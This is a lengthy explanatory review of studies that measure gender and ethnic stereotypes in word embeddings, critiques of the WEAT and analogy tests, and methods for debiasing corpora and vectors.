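A single pair such as "man" and "woman" does not reliably capture gender, because "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore calculated the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". The ten differences were not parallel, but one direction accounted for most of the variation among them, a far larger share than any one direction would for ten random vectors. They called this the gender direction and used it to remove gender from words that should be neutral.

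They also asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". Whether a word's vector was closer to "she" or "he" matched the workers' answers for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The vectors therefore reflected gender stereotypes almost as reliably as gender definitions.

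Gender even affects the similarity between words with no obvious connection to it. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" disappears without the gender direction. For "pitcher" and "softball", the figure was about zero, as it should be, because softball has pitchers.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" gives a hypothetical example of the harm this could do. Carnegie Mellon's website had pages for 127 computer science students that differed only in the student's name. Suppose a search engine uses an embedding to find pages related to "computer science". Male names are closer to words about computing than female names are, so John's page would rank above Mary's. The researchers didn't test a real search engine, and an effect this small would matter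 mostly when the pages are otherwise almost the same, as they are here.

### A century of text

Caliskan and colleagues suggested that their method might give access to the implicit associations of people psychologists can't test, such as historical populations. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues did something very similar in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), published in *PNAS* in 2018. They used embeddings that other researchers had trained separately on American books and other texts from each decade of the twentieth century. Instead of using the WEAT, they averaged the vectors for words about women and for words about men, and measured which average was closer to each occupation or adjective.

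They first checked the method against census data. In the Google News vectors, the share of women in an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in its score, a correlation of about 0.68. (*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a later review, gives 0.50.) The 0.68 is well below the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different occupations and measures, and mostly different vectors. The 0.90 is therefore better read as the result for one list of jobs than as a general property of embeddings.

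Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had scores near zero. The relationship between the score and the share of women stayed much the same over the decades. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women, whether the texts came from 1910 or 1990. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards zero as more women entered these occupations.

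#### Stereotype or fact

Given the census figures, the vectors might contain only facts about who does which job. Garg and colleagues tested this with the crowd workers' ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. Each taken alone, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores and the share of women accounted for 41%. When the researchers used both together, the ratings still predicted the scores but the share of women no longer did. If people consider a job more feminine than its share of women would suggest, its vector tends to have a more feminine score too.

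This is the best evidence in these studies that embeddings pick up stereotypes as well as statistics. It isn't conclusive, because the census data only roughly match the words for jobs. The census figures were for 2015, while the news articles came from a longer period, and one word can cover several jobs. These mismatches would make the share of women in a job look less important than it is. The crowd workers, by contrast, rated the same words whose vectors the researchers measured.

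#### How the associations changed

Garg and colleagues had no census data for adjectives, so they compared their scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated how typical 230 adjectives were of men or women. The scores for the 1970s and 1990s matched these ratings significantly better than chance. In the texts from 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate". In 1990 they were "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial". The largest shift came between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", became less associated with men over the century, while the associations of words for appearance did not change significantly.

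The researchers warn against overinterpreting single words. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but not among the top 100 in 1990, which fits the history of the diagnosis. But in the Google News vectors, it is more closely associated with women than "emotional" is, the opposite of what one would expect from this history.

The researchers used typical surnames to represent ethnic groups. The adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. The method could not cover Black Americans, because their most common surnames are almost the same as those of White Americans. In *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, words about Islam were more closely associated with terrorism than words about Christianity were, and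 the gap grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. Accurate reporting on the attacks and the people who carried them out can produce this association.

Many other researchers have since used embeddings to study a society's associations. *ML-EAT* (2024) counts the WEAT among the most widely adopted measures of bias in computational social science, and lists studies that compared gender associations across languages and between texts for children and adults. According to *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Kurdi and colleagues used embeddings from 600 billion words of online text to score 20 social groups on warmth and competence. The two traits were positively related in both the text and people's IAT scores, although a well-known theory predicts that they should be unrelated or even opposed.

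Garg and colleagues used the same method for every decade of the century, so the broad changes in the associations must come from the texts rather than the learning procedure. This partly supports the data-selection claim. A program that learned only from the books of 1990 would be unlikely to associate Asian surnames with "barbaric", but it would associate them with "passive" instead, and it would still place the average occupation closer to men than to women.

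## Whether the tests for bias in word embeddings measure what they claim

Bolukbasi, Caliskan, Garg and their colleagues all found prejudice in word embeddings by doing arithmetic on vectors. Later researchers found that some of this arithmetic can produce a prejudiced result from a text with no prejudice in it.

### Analogies that could not return "doctor"

The most famous result about sexism in embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the program that completed it could not have answered "computer programmer", because the standard software never returns a word that was in the question. This rule makes sense for "man is to king as woman is to what?", which needs a new word as its answer. But the obvious unprejudiced answer to "man is to doctor as woman is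 to what?" is "doctor", which the rule excludes.

Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and repeated the questions on the Google News vectors, using the usual arithmetic:

| Question | Words in the question excluded | Words in the question allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

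The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule against repeating a word from the question, the program also answers that man is to king as woman is to king. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, its accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 without the rule, mostly because it repeated a word from the question. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" usually moves the result so little that the starting word is still the nearest one. "Doctor" is therefore an almost automatic answer when the software allows it. "Nurse" is some evidence of an association with women, but much weaker than it seems, because the rule prevented the program from giving the same answer for both sexes.

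The questions can also be ambiguous. "Gynecologist" may have been the answer because gynecologists' patients are women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog" in the question, the answer was "veterinarian".

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different formula for their list of stereotyped pairs. It leaves less to the researcher, who supplies only "she" and "he", but the results still depend on its settings. They kept only the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist" (ranked 51,839th), and limited how far apart the words in a pair could be. By varying these two settings, Nissim and colleagues could get "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" or "woman" as the female counterpart of "doctor".

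A paper by Manzini and colleagues shows how easily researchers can find the prejudice they expect. Its title is the analogy "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", which the first version presented as evidence of bias against Black people. But the researchers had accidentally entered their query in reverse, and their program had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had searched lists of likely answers for ones that seemed prejudiced, and so mistook the opposite result for support for their hypothesis.

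Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in two later versions of the paper, which used different examples. In five of the second version's six analogies, the program ranked a word from the question higher than the answer they reported. Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce four of the six analogies in the third version, even when they only required the reported answer to be in the top ten. One of these four completed "christian is to familial as muslim is to" with "warzone", which ranked 7,172nd on average. By then the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics had shown analogies from the paper in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

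Nissim and colleagues still hold that embeddings encode human biases, and they cite the studies by Caliskan and Garg as evidence. But they argue that analogies are a bad way to show it.

### Who chooses the words

The WEAT compares similarities and doesn't have to pick an answer, so the problem with analogies does not affect it. But its result can depend on which words researchers choose for its lists. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compared "door" with "curtain". "Door" was the more male of the two when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", and the more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2 both times, the maximum possible.

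With one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because the difference between two scores is exactly twice their standard deviation. The scores of "door" and "curtain" differed by only 0.021 in the first comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a p-value of zero for that comparison and call the association highly significant, which overstates the flaw. There are only two ways to divide two words, so a result like this would occur by chance half the time. The p-value is zero only if one counts just the divisions that score strictly higher than the real one. The original tests had several target words in each list, so their results could not have come from using single-word lists.

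Longer lists can have other faults. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. One list of words for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with housework would partly have compared words for women with each other. A list of Black surnames and a list of White surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

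Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to unpleasant words. The lists all gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so the scholar could find a large difference between the genres with one list and none with another. Some variation is unsurprising, since one of the lists included "nanny" and "socialite". van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and confirmed most of these findings.

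The original WEAT results are less open to this objection than many later ones. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychological studies, so they at least could not pick words to suit the vectors, and their finding of racial bias held with more than one list.

### How common a word is

Word frequency is a more serious problem, especially for the result about race. Embeddings tend to put words of similar frequency near each other, whatever the words mean. People also use positive words more often than negative ones.

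Suppose that writers say exactly the same kinds of things about people called Emily and people called Lakisha, but mention Emily far more often. Suppose also that the pleasant words in the test are common and the unpleasant ones rare, and that two words have a cosine of 0.3 if they are about equally common and 0.1 if they are not. The WEAT would then give these scores:

| | Cosine with pleasant words (common) | Cosine with unpleasant words (rare) | Score |
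|---|---|---|---|
| Emily (common) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lakisha (rare) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

With two long lists of such names, the effect size would be 2, although nobody had written anything prejudiced.

Real text is less extreme, but the effect exists there too. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) put all the words of the English Wikipedia in random order. This destroys every association between words but leaves each word as common as it was. Embeddings trained on the shuffled text should contain no gender bias, but words that appeared more than about 10,000 times still came out as male on average, with large effect sizes. The researchers suspect this happens because the male words in the test are more common than the female ones. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text, and "she" 3.5 million.

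For *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until only about 10,000 uses of the word were left. This made "he" rarer without changing how it was used. But in GloVe vectors trained on the remaining text, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". They found similar distortions when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

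By the end of that experiment, "she" was over 300 times as common as "he". The imbalance is much smaller in ordinary text, so it probably distorts the usual gender tests much less. The distortion may be larger in tests that use names. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the rarest African-American names, but the ones they kept may still have been much rarer than the European-American ones.

#### The racial result across American cities

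van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested the racial WEAT on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas together, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. Using the names and attribute words from Caliskan and colleagues, they compared each area's WEAT score with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation.

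Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average IAT scores, with a correlation of 0.23. All five correlations were statistically significant and remained so when the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region, but three had the opposite sign from what was expected. For example, areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores.

The researchers then controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets compared with White names. None of the five relationships was still significant, and the one with the IAT fell to 0.06. Black names are rarer on Twitter in places where fewer Black people live, and rare names end up closer to negative words, so the WEAT had mostly measured how rare the names were. This explanation is less complete for residential segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with the ordinary controls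 and did not change when name frequency was added.

This doesn't prove that rarity also produced the original result. Van Loon and colleagues compared cities, using far less text than the web crawl used to train the vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested. A name that is rare on the web may still appear often enough for a program to learn how people write about it. But the vectors Caliskan and colleagues tested came from GloVe, which showed the strongest distortion in the experiments by Valentini and colleagues. Van Loon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that WEAT scores for minority names closely followed how often the names appeared.

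If rarity did produce the association, the WEAT still detected a real association in the vectors, but not one that showed the writers' prejudice. The crude program that scores film reviews by the pleasantness of their words would still mark down a film for having a character called Lakisha. The harm would be the same, but it would come from people writing less about Black Americans and from the way the learning procedure handles rare words, not from anything unpleasant they wrote.

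#### Counting words directly

Valentini and colleagues suggest an alternative that uses no vectors. It counts how often a word such as "nurse" appears near female words and near male words, and allows for how common the female and male words are:

bias = log(probability of "nurse" near female words ÷ probability of "nurse" near male words)

On the scrambled Wikipedia, this measure did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male for all words. But it counts only words that appear close together, so phrases like "male nurse" would distort it more than they distort embeddings.

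### What the size of a score means

Bolukbasi and colleagues also averaged the size of the gender scores of 327 occupations. They got 0.08, which they took as a sign that the vectors were biased. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) found that this average shrinks towards zero as the vectors get more dimensions, or numbers per word. Vectors with more dimensions tend to be less similar to each other, so the fall probably doesn't reflect less sexism. In many cases the number of dimensions affected the average more than the choice of corpus did.

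The order of the occupations was much steadier once the vectors had at least 128 dimensions. The finding that "nurse" is more female than "commander" is therefore more reliable than any figure for how sexist an embedding is.

The WEAT also depends on such settings, in some tests much more than in others. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained vectors of seven lengths on Wikipedia. With word2vec, the association of men with careers and women with family had an average effect size of 1.85, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The test for racial bias averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.33. With fastText, a method that also uses the letter sequences inside words, the racial result was about zero and the career result was reversed, at −0.49. Flowers were still more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were. The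 paper is only two pages long and wrongly gives the WEAT's range as −1 to 1, so an independent replication of the fastText results would be useful.

Many researchers still use the WEAT. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in embeddings and interprets a larger effect size as more bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends interpreting its results cautiously, but relies on the work of Ethayarajh and colleagues rather than new evidence.

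### Whether biased vectors make biased programs

Developers care about the WEAT mostly because they hope it can warn them about unfair products. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that researchers had assumed it could without testing this. The team made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training corpus or by pushing particular vectors together or apart. For each version, they measured bias with the WEAT and trained a program that used the vectors.

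One kind of program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is presumably the farmer, but a program that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. The other kind detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and the researchers checked whether it detected hate speech against different groups, such as men and women, equally well.

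Across hundreds of trained models, they found no relationship between the WEAT and the programs' bias that held in general. There was a moderate correlation for pronouns with word2vec, but none with fastText. In some of the hate speech tests the correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished program instead, though they still consider the WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts. (They did not test for the frequency problem.)

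Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier study had compared two different prejudices. Its WEAT word lists were about careers and family, or science and the arts, while the pronoun test was about jobs such as physician and secretary. So they took their WEAT lists from the pronoun test and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. Correlations between the two tests ranged from −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists and from 0.83 to 0.91 with the new ones.

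This shows that the WEAT can predict a program's bias if it uses the right words. But Katô and Miyao had raised or lowered the bias in their embeddings by targeting these same jobs and closely related words, so the test might be worse at comparing unaltered embeddings. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the program was about 10 percentage points more accurate on stereotyped sentences. It may have learned the stereotype from its own training data.

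For hate speech, the correlations were weak even with matched lists, and none of those for racial bias was significant. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the vectors of single words matter less. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar problem in language models. An internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with bias in applications, but it no longer did when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset.

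### What the IAT measures

The WEAT gets some of its authority from its resemblance to the IAT, but the meaning of IAT results is controversial. The main criticism is that the IAT measures people's associations, not their beliefs or behavior. Someone who knows from films and newspapers that others associate Black men with danger may pair the words quickly while rejecting the idea. Lee's study of cooperation illustrates the gap between associations and behavior.

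This criticism matters most when someone uses the IAT to judge an individual. Caliskan and colleagues needed the IAT only to show that an association is common, and an average over many people can do that even if single scores mean little. But the criticism does limit what the match between the two tests can prove. The match shows that people and word vectors share an association, which some of those people may disapprove of.

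*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the WEAT also mixes explicit and implicit bias. A corpus contains both opinions that writers state openly and associations they reveal without noticing. A word's vector combines the two, unlike the reaction times in an IAT, so calling a WEAT result a measure of implicit bias is misleading.

### Which of the original findings hold up

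The link between gender and occupations is well established. Several teams found it with different measures, corpora and word lists, and the scores match both employment statistics and people's ratings of the jobs. Word frequency could push common occupations towards "he", but it is unlikely to put 50 jobs in nearly the same order as the census. The association of men with careers and women with family is also well supported for word2vec and GloVe, though not for fastText. These results are enough to support the weak form of the inheritance claim without the analogies.

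The racial result is weaker than it looked in 2016. It appeared in web text and in news, and with several word lists, so it may well be partly real, but nobody knows how much of it is due to rare names. A good test would use European-American and African-American names that are equally common in the corpus. The finding that young people's names are more pleasant than old people's is weaker still. It did not hold in the news vectors, and the effect averaged −0.02 in the word2vec vectors that Rai and Awekar trained on Wikipedia.

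Word frequency may also have affected the changes Garg and colleagues found over the twentieth century, because the ratio of "he" to "she" in American books changed during that time. But their scores kept the same relationship to the share of women in each occupation from decade to decade, so most of the change they found for occupations is probably real.

Three other conclusions have little or no support. The stereotyped analogies don't show how biased an embedding is, because the software excluded the unbiased answers. A higher WEAT score doesn't generally mean that a program built on the vectors will treat people less fairly. And the closeness of European-American names to pleasant words doesn't help explain why employers preferred applicants with those names, because the names could have got the same scores by being more common.

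## Removing the associations by changing the texts or the vectors

The link between gender and occupations held up well under criticism, so it is a good one to try to remove. If the data-selection claim is right, a developer should be able to avoid the link by picking a better corpus, or by deleting or rewriting the passages that cause it. Researchers have tried all three, and have also tried correcting the vectors after training, which takes much less work.

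### Choosing another source

Wikipedia looks promising as a training text because its rules require editors to write from a neutral point of view. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large archive of newswire reports. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) trained GloVe vectors on twenty years of the *New York Times* and on Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller encyclopedia in basic English. The table lists the earlier WEAT effect sizes from Caliskan and colleagues first, followed by those from these two papers. In the first three columns of scores, a positive number means the first topic is closer to men. In the last column, it means musical instruments are closer than weapons to pleasant words.

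| Corpus | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts | Career / family | Instruments / weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Google News | 0.97 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.63 |
| Gigaword newswire | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 | – |
| *New York Times* | – | 1.14 | – | 1.32 |
| Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.88 | – |
| Simple English Wikipedia | – | 0.96 | – | 0.11 |

Gender stereotypes appear everywhere anyone tested for them, and Wikipedia is no better than the news. The exact sizes of the measured effects mean little because the researchers used different methods and settings. Hall Maudslay and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's articles describe women and men in different language, and that it is less likely to treat a woman as notable than a man of equal stature. A rule about the tone of each article can't correct for the articles that are missing as a result.

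The program trained on Simple English Wikipedia learned to associate science with men. It did not learn that people find flutes more pleasant than guns, apparently because the corpus has only 17 million words.

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, tested GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. They replaced the WEAT's short lists of attribute words with longer ones from a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse texts. European-American names were still closer to positive words than African-American names were, though the researchers did not allow for how common the names are. Male and female names differed clearly in their association with careers and family when the researchers used the sixteen names from the original test, but hardly differed in a much longer list of baby names. The longer list probably contains many rare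 names with unreliable vectors, which may explain the weaker result.

Sutton and colleagues also compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with British employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57, well below the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for American jobs. "Secretary" had one of the most male associations, presumably because newswire reports mention so many secretaries of state.

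Speech and fiction contain the stereotypes too. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, looked for them in more than 65 million words of conversations, books, films and television, some for or by children and some for adults, and found them in every corpus. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared embeddings in 25 languages with the IAT results of more than 600,000 people. The association between men and careers was stronger in some languages than in others, and speakers of those languages tended to have a stronger association themselves. It is hard to say whether the language shapes its speakers' associations or the speakers shape the language.

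The kind of prejudice varies with the source of the text. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, wrote a program that sorts first names into groups by their vectors and lists the words unusually close to each group. Crowd workers then picked out the words that were most offensive and closest to common stereotypes. For the Google News vectors, these included "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "aggravated robbery". For two sets of vectors from web text, they included slurs and "pornstar". Journalists report on crime but don't print slurs, so a developer who chose news as the more respectable source would have avoided the slurs but still ended up with vectors that associate some names with robbery.

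MIT's Norman, the captioning program trained on a forum about death, is the extreme case of selection, but it shows only that a bad enough source can ruin a program. Supporting the data-selection claim would require a source that is broad enough to be useful but doesn't contain the prejudice. For gender stereotypes in English, none of these researchers found one.

### Deleting the documents responsible

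A developer could also delete only the documents that contribute most to the bias, but must first identify them. The obvious way is to delete one document, train a new embedding and see how the WEAT score changes. Testing every article in the *New York Times* corpus this way would mean training 1.4 million embeddings, one for each article.

Brunet and colleagues found a way to use a single trained embedding to estimate the effect of deleting an article. GloVe's table of word counts is the sum of smaller tables, one for each article, so deleting an article means subtracting its counts.

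Training stops where the program's total error is as small as possible, like a ball that has come to rest at the bottom of a valley. Subtracting an article's counts changes the shape of the valley slightly, so the ball is now on a slope. The steepness of the slope and the curvature of the valley show roughly how far away the new bottom is:

new vector ≈ old vector − (slope without the article − slope with it) ÷ curvature

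Statisticians call this an influence function. With many numbers to adjust at once, the curvature is a matrix, and "dividing" by it means multiplying by its inverse. For the *New York Times* embedding, this matrix would have about 86 million rows and 86 million columns, far too many to work with. GloVe learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Brunet and colleagues treated the neighbour vectors and the adjustments for word frequency as fixed. Each word's own vector then changes independently of the others, so each word needs a matrix with only 200 rows and 200 columns. The program needs to do this only for the words in the 32-word test whose counts the article affects. It then recalculates the WEAT score with the new vectors, and the change in the score is the article's estimated contribution.

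They could not check the estimate for a single article, because chance alone makes two embeddings of the same corpus differ by more than the estimated effect. Instead, they deleted whole sets of articles, trained new embeddings and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes.

In Simple English Wikipedia, which had 29,344 articles, they deleted the articles with the largest estimated effects on the test of science and arts:

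| Articles deleted | Change in score when chosen to lower it | Change in score when chosen to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the association reversed, so that science became the subject more closely associated with women. In the *New York Times*, deleting 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed it. Deleting 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. Deleting the 10,000 most influential articles, as identified with GloVe, also reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. The embeddings solved ordinary analogies about as well as before.

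The articles themselves complicate this apparent support for the data-selection claim. The one that contributed most to the stereotype was an obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory". Another was a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Both are accurate reports, and no editor would call them bad data. One of the articles that did most to weaken the stereotype was about discrimination against women in astronomy. Some influential articles used only synonyms for the test's science and art words, so a search for offending sentences would have missed them.

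The number of articles about astronomy is also suspicious. "Astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test, and many of the other influential articles contained "hers", the rarest of the female words. A rare word's vector depends on a few documents, so deleting them can move it a long way. Each list has only eight words, so one word's movement can noticeably change the average. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this weakness to manipulate a WEAT score. Deleting 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles therefore probably caused the reversal by removing much of the program's data on a few rare words. The reversal doesn't mean that those articles contained the newspaper's sexism. The researchers did not test whether the same deletions affected other stereotypes, such as those about careers and family.

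### Adding sentences with the gender swapped

If ordinary, accurate articles cause the association, balancing them makes more sense than deleting them. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies every training example and swaps the gendered words in the copy, using a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". The learner trains on both versions, with the same correct answer for each. A corpus that contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen" then also contains "the man cleaned the kitchen", so the word "kitchen" no longer helps to tell men from women.

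Swapping gendered words needs some exceptions. "Her" becomes "his" in "her teacher" but "him" in "I saw her". Words that refer to a named person stay as they are, because otherwise Queen Elizabeth would become King Elizabeth.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and on a program that predicts the next word. They gave the pronoun programs pairs of sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and "The doctor ran because she is late", and measured how much more strongly each program linked the doctor to one pronoun than the other. Their bias score was the average size of this gap across many occupations. They also tried editing the word vectors with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

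| Program | Treatment | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (higher performance score is better) | none | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| | swapped copies | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| | edited vectors | 67.1 | 2.03 |
| | both | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Next word (lower performance score is better) | none | 83.4 | 0.054 |
| | swapped copies, with exceptions | 84.0 | 0.029 |
| | swapped copies, no exceptions | 83.6 | 0.008 |
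| | edited vectors | 1,128 | 0.015 |

The next-word program's performance score is its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. Editing the program's vectors after training ruined this score, because the rest of the program had adapted to the old vectors. Editing vectors before training is safer, but the effect may not last. In another pronoun program, which kept adjusting its vectors as it learned, editing them beforehand reduced the bias by only 15%, because the program relearned the association from the unchanged text.

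Gender-swapping the training data barely reduced performance. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) also reports no significant loss from this method in a later pronoun program. This counts against the strong form of the inheritance claim, at least for pronouns, because the programs lost much of their prejudice but remained about as competent. But the bias test swaps the same pronouns as the treatment, so it was bound to show an improvement. Lu and colleagues themselves say one would expect the simplest version of the treatment to remove the bias completely by this measure.

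The method also has practical drawbacks. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) mentions that it greatly enlarges the data and lengthens training, and that careless swapping produces nonsense such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause". Swapping is also unusually easy in English. In more inflected languages, other words in the sentence have to change to match the new gender. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids this problem for translation programs by swapping the English sentences and having an existing program translate them. The list of word pairs can also preserve a stereotype. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", which, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, treats "manager" as a male word.

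#### Swapping names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that the exception for named people could strengthen the associations. If a text says of Tom, "He is a successful and powerful executive," the program does not change "he" because it refers to Tom. The copy is therefore identical to the original, and the corpus now links "he" to "executive" twice.

They solved this by swapping the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each sex from American birth records and paired names that were about equally common and equally specific to one sex. Pairing James with the much rarer Sybil would make Sybil a new marker of male contexts, and pairing John with Taylor, which both sexes use, would often fail to change the gender. To keep the corpus the same size, they also replaced each document with its swapped version with a probability of one half, instead of adding swapped copies.

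On newswire, this worked well for two of the three stereotypes. The effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 1.32 to −0.19, and for science and arts from 1.50 to 0.48. For careers and family, it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45, although this test uses names. On Wikipedia, the improvement was much smaller, and all three associations remained significant. The effect size for science and arts, for example, fell from 1.51 to 1.37.

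So even when a program randomly swaps male and female words in a corpus, the resulting vectors aren't neutral. Part of the reason must be that the lists of words to swap are incomplete, since they contain no surnames, and words like "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no counterpart.

How this result bears on the data-selection claim depends on whether swapping counts as selecting data. It shows that a developer who controls the text can weaken the prejudice. But half of the resulting corpus is about people who don't exist, such as a female Tom. Nobody could have obtained that corpus by choosing more carefully among texts that people had written, so the result also fits the weak form of the inheritance claim.

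### Editing the vectors

Most developers in 2016 downloaded pretrained embeddings and could not change the training text. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore designed hard debiasing, a method that changes only the vectors.

It begins with the gender direction, which they had calculated from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". Next, someone has to decide which words are allowed to have a gender. The researchers chose 218 words with the help of dictionary definitions, such as "brother" and "queen", and trained a program to find similar ones among the three million in the Google News embedding. This gave 6,449 gendered words. The method treats all the others as neutral and changes them as follows, where *g* is the gender direction with a length of 1:

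neutral word = original vector − (original vector · *g*) × *g*

The dot product measures how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction, and the subtraction removes that component. The method then rescales the vector to a length of 1.

Removing the gender component from a word like "nurse" isn't enough to make it equally close to "she" and "he", because those two words also differ in other ways. In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, the first number represents gender. "Nurse" is (0.36, 0.48, 0.80), "she" is (0.80, 0.60, 0) and "he" is (−0.60, 0.64, 0.48). "Nurse" starts out closer to "she". After its first number is set to zero, it is much closer to "he", because "nurse" and "he" both have positive third numbers, while the third number of "she" is zero.

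A last step, called equalising, fixes this. For each pair such as "she" and "he", the method replaces the two words' components outside the gender direction with the pair's average. It then places the words at equal distances on either side of zero along the gender direction, so each vector has a length of 1. In the example, "she" becomes (0.75, 0.62, 0.24) and "he" becomes (−0.75, 0.62, 0.24).

| | Similarity of "nurse" to "she" | Similarity of "nurse" to "he" |
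|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| After removing gender from "nurse" | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| After equalising "she" and "he" | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every neutral word is now equally close to "she" and "he", and to both words in each of the other equalised pairs. Equalising can also remove useful differences, such as the one that lets English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that keeps more of the original vectors, but it removed less of the bias.

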